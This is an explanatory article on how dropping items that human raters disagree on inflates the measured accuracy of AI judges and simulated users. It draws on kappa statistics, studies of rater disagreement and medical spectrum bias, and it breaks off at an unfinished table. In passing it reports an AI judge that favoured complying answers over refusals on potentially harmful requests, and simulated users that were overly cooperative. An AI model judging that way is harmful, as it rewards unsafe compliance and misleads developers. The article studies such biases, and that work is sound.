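# How discarding human disagreement inflates the validated accuracy of AI proxies

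## Checking AI judges and simulated users against people

People who build AI systems need other people to grade the systems' outputs and to play the user during tests. Both tasks take time and money, and AI models now do a good deal of each. An AI system that takes a person's place in either role is called a proxy. Before relying on a proxy, researchers compare it with the people it replaces, and they often summarize the comparison as the percentage of items on which the proxy and the human raters gave the same answer. In a fair number of studies, this percentage excludes the items on which the human raters disagreed with one another.

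An AI judge, also called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for "large language model"), rates or compares outputs in place of human raters. The model receives a text, image or video with instructions and returns a verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, sort the verdicts into scores (such as 1 to 5), yes-or-no answers, choices between two candidates, and selections from a longer list. Comparisons of two candidates may force a choice or allow a tie, sometimes split into "both good" and "both bad". AI judges are attractive because the alternatives have drawbacks. Expert raters grasp context but are expensive, hard to scale and inconsistent. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text, which is cheap and repeatable but misses a lot of meaning.

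A user simulator is a model that plays the human user in tests of another AI system. Testing an agent that rebooks flights, for example, requires someone to state a request, answer the agent's questions and object when it gets something wrong. Recruiting people for every run is costly and makes comparisons hard to repeat, according to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), so a second model writes the user's messages. Some simulators also give feedback on the agent, which makes them judges.

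Both AI judges and simulated users can be wrong without showing it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges. One of them, the small model Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts every time (a test–retest reliability of 0.992), yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. A simulated user's errors distort the scores of the agents tested with it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants and found the simulators so cooperative that agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) points out that builders of agent benchmarks had mostly not checked their simulated users against people.

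### The steps of a validation

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents remember things over long tasks, validates its AI judge in a fairly typical way. It uses a model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether agents' answers are correct, and it checked this judge on a sample of 300 answers, 50 from each subset of the benchmark. At least two people, given the question and the reference answer, independently marked each answer correct or incorrect. A majority vote settled disagreements, with a third person added where needed. The result was the reference label, the label made from human ratings against which researchers score a proxy. The judge matched it on 278 of the 300 answers (92.67%).

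*AMA-Bench* reports the result as accuracy, which is how often a proxy gives the correct answer, where there is one. The figure actually measures agreement, which is how often the proxy matches a reference label that may itself be wrong. Accuracy and agreement should be similar when the task is to check an answer against a key, but they can differ when people rate something like the clarity of a summary. Software engineering researchers commonly treat the median or mean of several ratings as the truth. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) object that a single true rating may not exist for subjective criteria.

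For a user simulator the items are conversations, which can be checked in more than one way. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* lists similarity to human language and behaviour, consistency with the written description of the user, and agreement with people's assessments of the agent. Only the last gives a reference label of the kind just described. None of the checks is fully reliable. When the researchers altered a simulator to give one agent kinder feedback, four existing evaluation suites did not detect the change, even though it shifted the agents' scores and ranks.

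### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians, A and C, each classify the same 20 fetal heart recordings.

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

A and C give the same answer on 6 + 11 = 17 of the 20 recordings, so their percent agreement is 17/20, or 85%. The calculation is the same if A is an AI judge and C is the reference label.

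Some of that agreement would arise by luck. A calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal. If both had handed out their labels at random at those rates, they would coincide on "abnormal" for 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of recordings and on "normal" for 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, which makes 52% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, p_o, exceeds this chance agreement, p_e, as a fraction of the most by which it could:

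κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. If both doctors had called 90% of the recordings normal, they would have agreed on 82% by chance alone, and their 85% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.17. Removing items from a validation set can therefore change kappa just by changing the mix.

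*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, kept all its items when validating its judge. Over 180 comparisons with six human annotators, the judge reached 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71.

With three or more raters, "agreement" can be defined in several ways. Vanbelle and colleagues note that it can mean agreement among all the raters, agreement among a majority, or the average agreement across all pairs of raters, which is the most common choice. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, also handles larger panels and ordered scales.

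### Agreement filters

An agreement filter is any rule that keeps an item for validation only if the human raters agree enough. Items on which the raters gave different answers are contested items, and the fraction of items that survive the filter is the retained share. Filters come in several forms, which researchers often combine:

- unanimity, which keeps an item only if every rater gave the same answer
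- a minimum share of raters, such as 60%, behind the winning answer
- dropping ties and "no preference" answers
- keeping only confident labels, where raters had a strong preference or said they were sure

Keeping only the items on which all raters agree can discard most of a dataset. He and colleagues counted how often raters agreed completely in existing benchmarks. Where three people rated summaries of computer code from 1 to 5, they all gave the same score on 30% to 64% of items, depending on the criterion and the programming language. Where six people rated messages describing code changes, on a similar scale, they were unanimous on 21% of items for how well the message explained the reason for the change, and on 8.5% for how well it captured the change itself. In the UPHELD dataset of chatbot conversations, which *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026)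 introduced, all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the items. Unanimity is rarer with more raters or finer scales, so the same rule discards a larger share of items in some studies than in others.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) built training data for grammar correction by having three AI models compare pairs of corrections and keeping only the pairs on which all three agreed. Four people then labelled 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI verdict matched it on 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. This comparison also excludes the pairs on which the four people reached no consensus. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for models that score AI outputs, used a looser rule than unanimity but still discarded 15% of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus on which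 output was better.

In TasteBench, the benchmark Wu, Zeng and colleagues present in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), the task is to choose the better made of two posters, brand designs, book covers or technical designs. A pair counts only if at least three experts have rated it and at least 60% of them agree. This gate could not have removed any pairs in the pilot, because when three people choose between two options, at least two must agree, which is already 67%. All 250 pairs passed, 247 of them unanimously. With two options, a 60% gate can exclude a pair only if the panel has an even number of experts, who can tie, or at least seven, since a four-to-three split is 57%. Wu and colleagues concede that the gate "may discard theoretically interesting contested taste".

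They also suspect that their experts agreed so often because the pairs were easy. All five AI models in the pilot got every book, brand and technology pair right. Their scores differed only on the visual pairs, ranging from 84% to 91%. Picking clear-cut items for a benchmark can have much the same effect as filtering out items people disagree on, but it leaves no count of discarded items.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops answers without a preference when checking its benchmark's labels against human judgment. The benchmark, Taste-Bench (unrelated to TasteBench), consists of forks in the work of AI agents, points at which an agent could have gone either of two ways. Each label marks the direction that the recorded outcome favoured. To check the labels, two reviewers each answered 100 questions by reading summaries of what had happened after the fork and saying which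 decision had been better. They could also answer that neither was meaningfully better, or that the choice did not explain the difference in outcome. Pan and colleagues left out the 28 of the 200 judgments that had no clear preference. Of the remaining 172, 170 (98.8%) supported the label.

When the 28 excluded forks are counted, 170 of the 200 labels have explicit support, or 85%. That is not a corrected accuracy, because a reviewer who sees no better direction has not contradicted the label. But some of those forks may have had no better direction, and the 98.8% does not measure accuracy on those. The two reviewers agreed on 73 of the 74 questions where both picked a side (a kappa of 0.973), a figure that also leaves out the other 26 questions. This check tested labels derived from outcomes rather than an AI judge, but the arithmetic would be the same for a judge. Validations of judges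 drop ties too. For the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues followed the usual practice and computed match rates only on items that people had not called a tie.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember, gives the clearest reason to keep only confident labels. Participants compared two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" verdicts were inconsistent, so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. It does seem unfair to penalize a model for missing a preference that the person may not hold a few days later. But users have many slight preferences, and this test set doesn't measure how a model handles them.

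In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can tell sound research plans from unsound ones, using labels from the peer reviewers of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They kept only papers whose reviewers had a mean confidence of at least 3 out of 5 and similar soundness scores (a standard deviation below 15% after normalization). They labeled papers with a mean soundness score of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound, and dropped those in between. These filters, along with other steps such as checks on the text extracted from each paper, reduced 35,209 submissions to 1,099 proposals.

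Their data allow a small test of further filtering. Machine-learning researchers made new judgments of 327 of the proposals, with one expert judging each proposal from the plan alone. Measured against the expert labels on all 327, twelve AI models caught on average about 35% of the unsound proposals and recognized 91% of the sound ones. On the subset where the expert agreed with the reviewers' label, the figures were nearly the same, at 37% and 92%. But all 327 proposals had already passed the reviewer-agreement filter, so the comparison shows the effect of a second filter, not how the models would have done on the papers whose reviewers disagreed.

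### Majority votes and discussion

Unlike an agreement filter, majority voting, as in *AMA-Bench*, keeps disputed items in the validation set. But it hides the dispute, since a label that won 2–1 counts as much as one that won 3–0. Resolving disagreements through discussion has the same effect. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish checked 500 sentences and agreed on 414 of them, with a kappa of 0.66. They then reached a consensus on the other 86, and the researchers scored AI judges on all 500. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which concerns long research reports, discussion raised the annotators' agreement on rankings from 63% to about 85%.

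These methods can produce wrong labels, through a narrow vote or a persuasive colleague, and a judge that gives the right answer is then marked wrong. But the score still covers every item in the sample, whereas a filter changes which items it covers. Agreement filters usually favour items that people find clear, though other filters can make a test harder. *DeepResearch RewardBench* excluded pairs of reports whose scores lay more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale for that purpose.

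Anyone who uses a proxy needs to know its accuracy on all the items it will be used on, including contested ones. The inflation is the proxy's accuracy on the retained items minus its accuracy on all items. It would be zero if the proxy did equally well on retained and discarded items, but in the UPHELD data, how often an AI judge matched the winning human answer depended heavily on how many of the five raters had chosen that answer.

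## Why human raters disagree

When a validation discards an item, the loss depends on why the raters disagreed about it. A rater may have made a mistake, or the correct answer may be hard to find. The item may be indeterminate, meaning more than one answer is reasonable. The raters may also come from groups that apply different standards.

### An example of each source

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) documents a clear slip. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements according to whether the first made the second true (entailment), made it false (contradiction) or left it open (neutral). They could give more than one label and had to explain each. In one pair, the first statement described little effort to convert people in Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence there, and the second claimed that the Jesuits had helped to convert them. All four annotators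 chose contradiction. One also entered entailment, but the explanation, about a speaker who does not understand, matched nothing in the item. When the annotators reviewed all the labels anonymously at least a month later, all four rejected that one, including the person who had entered it. Discarding such an item removes an ordinary, easy question. If slips occur at random, discarding the affected items shrinks the sample without making it easier.

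Other items have a correct answer that many raters miss. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of chatbot answers where people disagreed about which was better. In one prompt, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One answer offered the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. A rater who knows some number theory will mark that answer down, but others may prefer it. Discarding the pair removes a test of whether an AI judge knows the mathematics, so a judge that would have chosen the wrong answer gets a higher score.

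Another prompt in the same data was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so a judge can prefer either without being wrong. Discarding the pair hides whether the judge treats the two readings as equally good or always favours the same one.

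Raters split over two answers to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, probably because their standards differed. One answer rejected physical discipline altogether and the other listed some methods. People who consider any physical punishment of animals cruel will prefer the refusal, and people who don't may prefer the list. Zhang and colleagues do not report who voted which way, so the example illustrates a group difference but does not prove one, though they cite earlier research in which judgments of acceptability varied with people's backgrounds. Discarding the pair removes evidence of whose standard the judge applies.

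Disagreement on a real item often has more than one of these sources. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that ambiguity in a text can lead different groups to read it in systematically different ways. The votes alone rarely reveal the cause, since any of these sources can produce a 2–1 split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders and found that agreement between the two fell sharply on texts that divided the humans. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions. But difficulty could produce the same pattern, since both people and models would make more mistakes on a hard text that has a definite answer.

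Annotators' explanations help to separate the causes of disagreement. In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators reviewed their 1,933 explained labels and upheld 1,712 of them, or 89%. After the researchers removed the labels that no annotator who had given them still supported, the items kept an average of 1.5 different labels each, down from about 1.8. Slips were common, but most of the variation remained after their removal. The researchers had drawn the items from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary data should contain less variation. Also, a withdrawn label isn't always a slip. One annotator judged that a price "as low as 5 or 6 cents" contradicted a claim that the product can cost as much as $5, and later took this back, although two other annotators found the reasoning sound.

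### When accuracy is well defined

Accuracy requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is rating. The Jesuit item and the question of whether the sieve of Eratosthenes finds generators both have one. Finding it may take a second look or an expert, but a proxy that gives the correct answer is accurate regardless of what the panel said.

The PostgreSQL request has no single correct answer. If three of five raters prefer the command prompt, a judge that agrees with them is marked correct and a judge that disagrees is marked incorrect, though neither has made an error. In the pet example, a judge can be right by one group's standard and wrong by another's. Suppose two groups of equal size give opposite answers to every item in a set. A judge that always sides with one group is 100% accurate by that group's standard, 0% accurate by the other's, and agrees with a randomly chosen rater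 half the time. An accuracy figure is therefore meaningful only if it is reported with the group whose standard was used.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the difference as an equation. The label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, and the other terms are errors. The term β_j comes from the item's difficulty or ambiguity, ρ_i from the rater's stable tendencies, and σ_ijt from temporary causes such as fatigue. If a rater agrees one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and denies it another day, the error belongs to σ_ijt. A rater who lacks medical knowledge might deny on both days that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, which is an error in ρ_i.

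This equation assumes one truth for all raters, because the true label μ_j has no rater index. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let the true label vary by rater as well as by item, so a lasting difference between two people need not be an error by either. They also propose a way to check which assumption fits a dataset better. Their β_j combines difficulty with ambiguity, which affect accuracy differently because a difficult item can still have a correct answer, whereas an ambiguous one may not. Other statistical models of raters that include item difficulty, such as those used to estimate inflation, have the same problem.

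### Disagreement about chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues drew their pairs from two datasets that developers use to train chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five annotators scoring each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues restored them. They counted a pair as diverging when the annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

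The researchers examined a sample of 100 diverging pairs per dataset and identified ten categories of cause, grouped into four classes. The percentages below are the share of diverging pairs to which each category applied. They add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several causes.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
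| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken answers | 14% | 24% |

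More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as an underspecified request or the style of the response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference and not annotation error. The table supports the claim about preference better than the claim about error. Its "Errors" class covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers, which some raters miss or forgive, and it has no category for the raters' own mistakes. The researchers also inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and a reader looking for a sensible reason to prefer either answer can usually find one. When three of them labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* withdrew 11% of their own labels, so raters' mistakes probably explain some of these disagreements too.

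The study then looked at how AI systems handle pairs of answers that divide people, starting with reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to produce high-scoring ones. A reward model ought to give two answers similar scores when people are split between them. The researchers trained one on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when people agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most people called a tie. On diverging pairs the gap was 1.22, about halfway between. The size of the gap also did not help identify the most divisive pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models trained to predict a spread of human scores instead of a single value did better, scoring up to 0.65.

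An AI judge had much the same problem. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on one, 73.8% of the diverging pairs, and only 42.6% of the pairs that most people called a tie. It could sometimes recognize two equally good answers, but it didn't call more ties when people were divided. The HelpSteer2 figures were closer together, at 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9% respectively.

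The judge also tended to favor one type of answer on diverging pairs. When one answer to a potentially harmful request complied and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. For underspecified requests, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. On 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time.

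Because of these biases, Zhang and colleagues recommend that general tests of chatbots use only items on which people agree. Such a filter makes sense there because it keeps a biased judge from penalizing a chatbot for a legitimate policy of refusing or asking questions. That reason doesn't apply when validating the judge. Dropping the divisive pairs from that validation would have hidden the judge's preference for compliance, which would still affect every later use of the judge on such requests.

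### How forced choices hide indeterminacy

MultiPref let annotators report a tie, but many rating tasks require a single answer even when several are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models how raters answer in such tasks. Each rater has a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. If the question is whether a text is toxic, the response set can be {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}. Under forced choice, a rater whose set is {yes, no} must still pick one, and might pick "yes" out of caution, "no" to give the text the benefit of the doubt, or either at random. The model therefore also includes the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option.

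A rater's single pick does not show their response set, which is all the answers they find reasonable. Suppose 60% of raters label a text toxic and 40% label it not toxic. Every rater may be sure of their answer, or every rater may find both answers reasonable and 60% happened to pick toxic. Infinitely many mixtures of response sets produce the same split.

The hidden part matters when someone acts on the ratings. Guerdan and colleagues describe it with a number β, the probability that a rater who picked no would also have accepted yes. If 30% of raters pick yes and β is 0.3, the share who consider yes reasonable is

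0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51

A platform that removes any text that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should remove this one, even though 70% of the forced-choice answers were "no".

AI judges also differ from people, and from one another, in how they choose between answers that seem reasonable. An invented example shows how this can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. People and two AI judges are asked whether each of 100 texts is toxic. Sixty are plainly harmless, 20 are plainly toxic and 20 are borderline. For the borderline texts, people find both yes and no reasonable but answer no when they have to choose. Judge X also finds both reasonable but answers yes when it has to choose. Judge Y finds only no reasonable.

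| Texts | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 harmless | no | no | no |
| 20 toxic | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 borderline, one answer allowed | no | yes | no |
| 20 borderline, every reasonable answer marked | yes and no | yes and no | no |

When raters must choose one answer, Y matches them on all 100 texts and X on only 80, so the standard method selects Y. When raters can mark every answer they find reasonable, X matches them on all 100 and Y on 80. A platform that wants to remove anything people could reasonably call toxic needs X, because Y would let through all 20 borderline texts. Filtering out texts with low agreement would not have prevented the mistake, because the raters all answered no to the borderline texts when forced to choose, so those texts look unanimous and pass the filter.

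In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating against forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than the judges their own method selected. Typical losses were smaller, and the 31% figure depends on assumptions about the human raters. The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so the researchers had to try a range of values for β. The loss in practice depends on how often real raters would have accepted the answer they passed over.

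Their first recommendation is to remove the indeterminacy from the task, for instance by adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and defining when to use it. An item that was indeterminate under the old instructions then has a correct answer, so accuracy on it is well defined. Where no such rule is possible, they recommend having raters mark every reasonable answer and scoring the judge against the spread of those answers.

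### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

Even a panel whose members agree may be applying a standard that other people don't share. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested this on SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. Across the four qualities, the mean correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

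One crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. When the judge was scaled from the smallest Qwen model to one 64 times its size, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

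The two panels seem to have been rating different things. The identity of the system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The article explained more of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, 11% to 16%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The experts' ratings are more useful for ranking summarization systems, but that doesn't make them correct in general, and Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right.

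The cause of the split is uncertain because the panels also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, while the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. Much of the agreement in the final expert ratings may therefore come from the procedure.

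High agreement within a panel doesn't show that another panel would agree with it. A filter that uses only the experts' ratings would keep any summary on which all three experts agreed, however differently the crowdworkers rated it. Pooling the two panels' ratings would make many of these summaries contested, and the same filter would then discard them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) also scores AI judges against separate groups of annotators, and reports that the groups differ a good deal on individual items even when this does not show up in a small leaderboard. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval met the requirements for a full item-by-item comparison, so it is unclear how often panels diverge this far.

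## Spectrum bias in medical diagnostic tests

Medical researchers learned the risk of validating on clear cases long before anyone used AI judges. A new test would do very well on plainly ill patients and plainly healthy volunteers, then do worse on the people doctors needed to test. Spectrum bias is the error in a test's estimated accuracy caused by studying cases that are easier or harder than those met in use. An agreement filter selects cases in a similar way, by removing items on which human raters disagreed. The medical studies therefore give some idea of how far a filter could raise a proxy's score, although the comparison does not hold in every respect.

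### Sensitivity, specificity and the diagnostic odds ratio

To validate a diagnostic test, researchers compare it with a reference standard, a more trustworthy way of finding out who has the disease, such as a biopsy. Suppose that 100 people with a disease and 100 people without it take a test:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 20 |
| Test negative | 10 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 80%. Both measures also apply to an AI judge that looks for faults. In the results of Ho and colleagues, the models' sensitivity was the share of unsound research proposals they caught, and their specificity was the share of sound proposals they recognized as sound.

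A doctor with a test result in hand wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. For that, the doctor needs the likelihood ratios:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125

The odds of disease after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If one patient in ten has the disease, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises them to 1 to 2, a 33% chance of disease.

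The diagnostic odds ratio is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one, here 4.5 / 0.125 = 36. A useless test has a ratio of 1. Researchers who pool studies favor this measure because it summarizes a test's performance in one number. But if sensitivity rises while specificity falls, the two changes can offset each other and leave the odds ratio the same.

### Spectrum effects and spectrum bias

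In statistical theory, sensitivity and specificity are fixed properties of a test. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, trace the challenge to this view back to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Promising new tests had repeatedly failed in practice because the samples used to evaluate them differed from the patients doctors went on to test. Many diseases vary in severity, and a test that catches severe cases can easily miss mild ones.

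In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) reanalysed data on 1,781 French women who had a cervical smear test. Every woman had the reference standard, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Some had come for a routine smear, and others to a referral clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal.

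| | Women | With disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.12 |

The smear test detected a much larger share of cases at the clinic than in routine screening, but it also gave many more false positives there. A doctor who applied the clinic's figures to screening would badly underestimate the chance of disease after a positive smear. Among the screened women, the odds of disease before the test were 70 to 1,250. With the likelihood ratio measured in screening, the chance of disease after a positive smear is 41%. With the clinic's ratio, the estimate would be only 12%.

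Elie and Coste call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between subgroups a spectrum effect. They speak of spectrum bias only when the difference also changes the likelihood ratios, and therefore the probabilities that doctors work with. When pathologists read the smears in the normal way, age produced a spectrum effect but no detectable spectrum bias once the analysis allowed for the clinic and for infection with human papillomavirus, the virus that causes cervical cancer. The word "detectable" matters, because the two likelihood ratios together fix the specificity:

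specificity = (LR₊ − 1) / (LR₊ − LR₋)

The positive and negative likelihood ratios together determine both sensitivity and specificity. If either measure really differs between two groups, at least one of the ratios must differ too, even if the study is too small to detect it.

For validation, it is more useful to distinguish estimates by how they are used. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) note that some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" in all cases, because an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. It becomes biased when someone applies it to a different group. Likewise, an AI judge's score on items where human raters all agreed correctly describes its performance on those items, and misleads only when a developer quotes it for everything the judge will rate.

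Differences between subgroups can also come from what the reader knows about each case, not only from how difficult the cases are. In the smear study, two pathologists also read each slide without knowing the woman's history, and settled disagreements by consensus. Specificity at the referral clinic was 77% with these readings, compared with 60% with the routine ones, and the setting no longer had a detectable effect on the likelihood ratios. Elie and Coste conclude that knowledge of the patient's history had influenced the routine readings. An AI judge could show a similar effect if its prompt included information for some items that it left out for others.

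### Sick patients and healthy controls

Diagnostic studies often recruit people with the disease separately from people without it, in what is called a case–control design. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that such studies start with people whose disease status is already known, so they tend to include many whose status is unusually clear-cut. Severe disease is easier to detect, which raises sensitivity. Healthy volunteers seldom have other conditions that resemble the disease, which raises specificity.

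Pavlou and colleagues compare two estimates of how much spectrum bias inflates measured accuracy. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) reviewed 184 diagnostic studies and found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high in case–control studies as in studies of ordinary patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Rutjes and colleagues (2006) used 31 meta-analyses and found that it was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. However, only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the result is compatible with a very large effect or with none.

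A threefold increase in the diagnostic odds ratio corresponds to a much smaller increase in sensitivity and specificity. If a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, its odds ratio is 16. Tripling that to 48 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 87%. If both start at 95%, tripling the odds ratio raises them to only 97%.

The reviews disagree about a milder form of selection, in which researchers do not enrol every eligible patient in turn. Rutjes and colleagues found odds ratios 1.5 times as high in such studies (interval 1.0 to 2.1), while Lijmer and colleagues found them 0.9 times as high (0.7 to 1.1). Pavlou and colleagues point out that the direction of the effect depends on who gets left out, since omitting complicated patients raises measured accuracy and omitting obvious ones lowers it. They suggest that the omission of complicated or ambiguous cases could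 explain why some studies of ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg reported 100% sensitivity and specificities of 92% to 100%. Those studies had chosen patients less strictly than a study of consecutive patients, which found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

All these comparisons are between different studies, which also differ in equipment, staff and reference standards. The effect also does not always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis of a rapid genetic test, repeated its analysis without the four studies that had separate control groups and found no material change. But sensitivity in the five remaining studies ranged from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

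The problem already affects AI systems that read medical images. Developers often validate these systems first on clearly diseased and clearly healthy patients, because such data are easier to collect and label. Pavlou and colleagues warn that this can inflate the systems' measured performance, since real patients may have several conditions at once or a condition that looks like the disease.

### One set of blood samples, with and without the borderline ones

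Einhauser and colleagues scored the same COVID-19 antibody tests on one set of blood samples, first with the borderline samples and then without them, which avoided the differences that arise when comparing separate studies. The samples came from a survey of 4,185 residents of the German county of Tirschenreuth. The researchers selected 430 people who had tested positive on at least one of three antibody tests and 426 of similar age and sex who had tested negative on all three. They weighted the results to represent the whole survey.

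Their reference standard was a neutralization assay, which measures how well blood serum blocks a safer stand-in for the virus. A value of 20 or more counted as positive. For the second analysis, the researchers removed the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100. The remaining 615 (72%) were clearly negative or clearly positive. The researchers chose these limits in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they did not select the limits to produce a dramatic result.

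The table gives each measure on all samples and then on the clear ones. The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) are the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. The ELISA is the researchers' own test, which can detect three types of antibody (IgG, IgA and IgM) separately or together.

| Test | Kappa | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % | Youden index | PPV, % | NPV, % |
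|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
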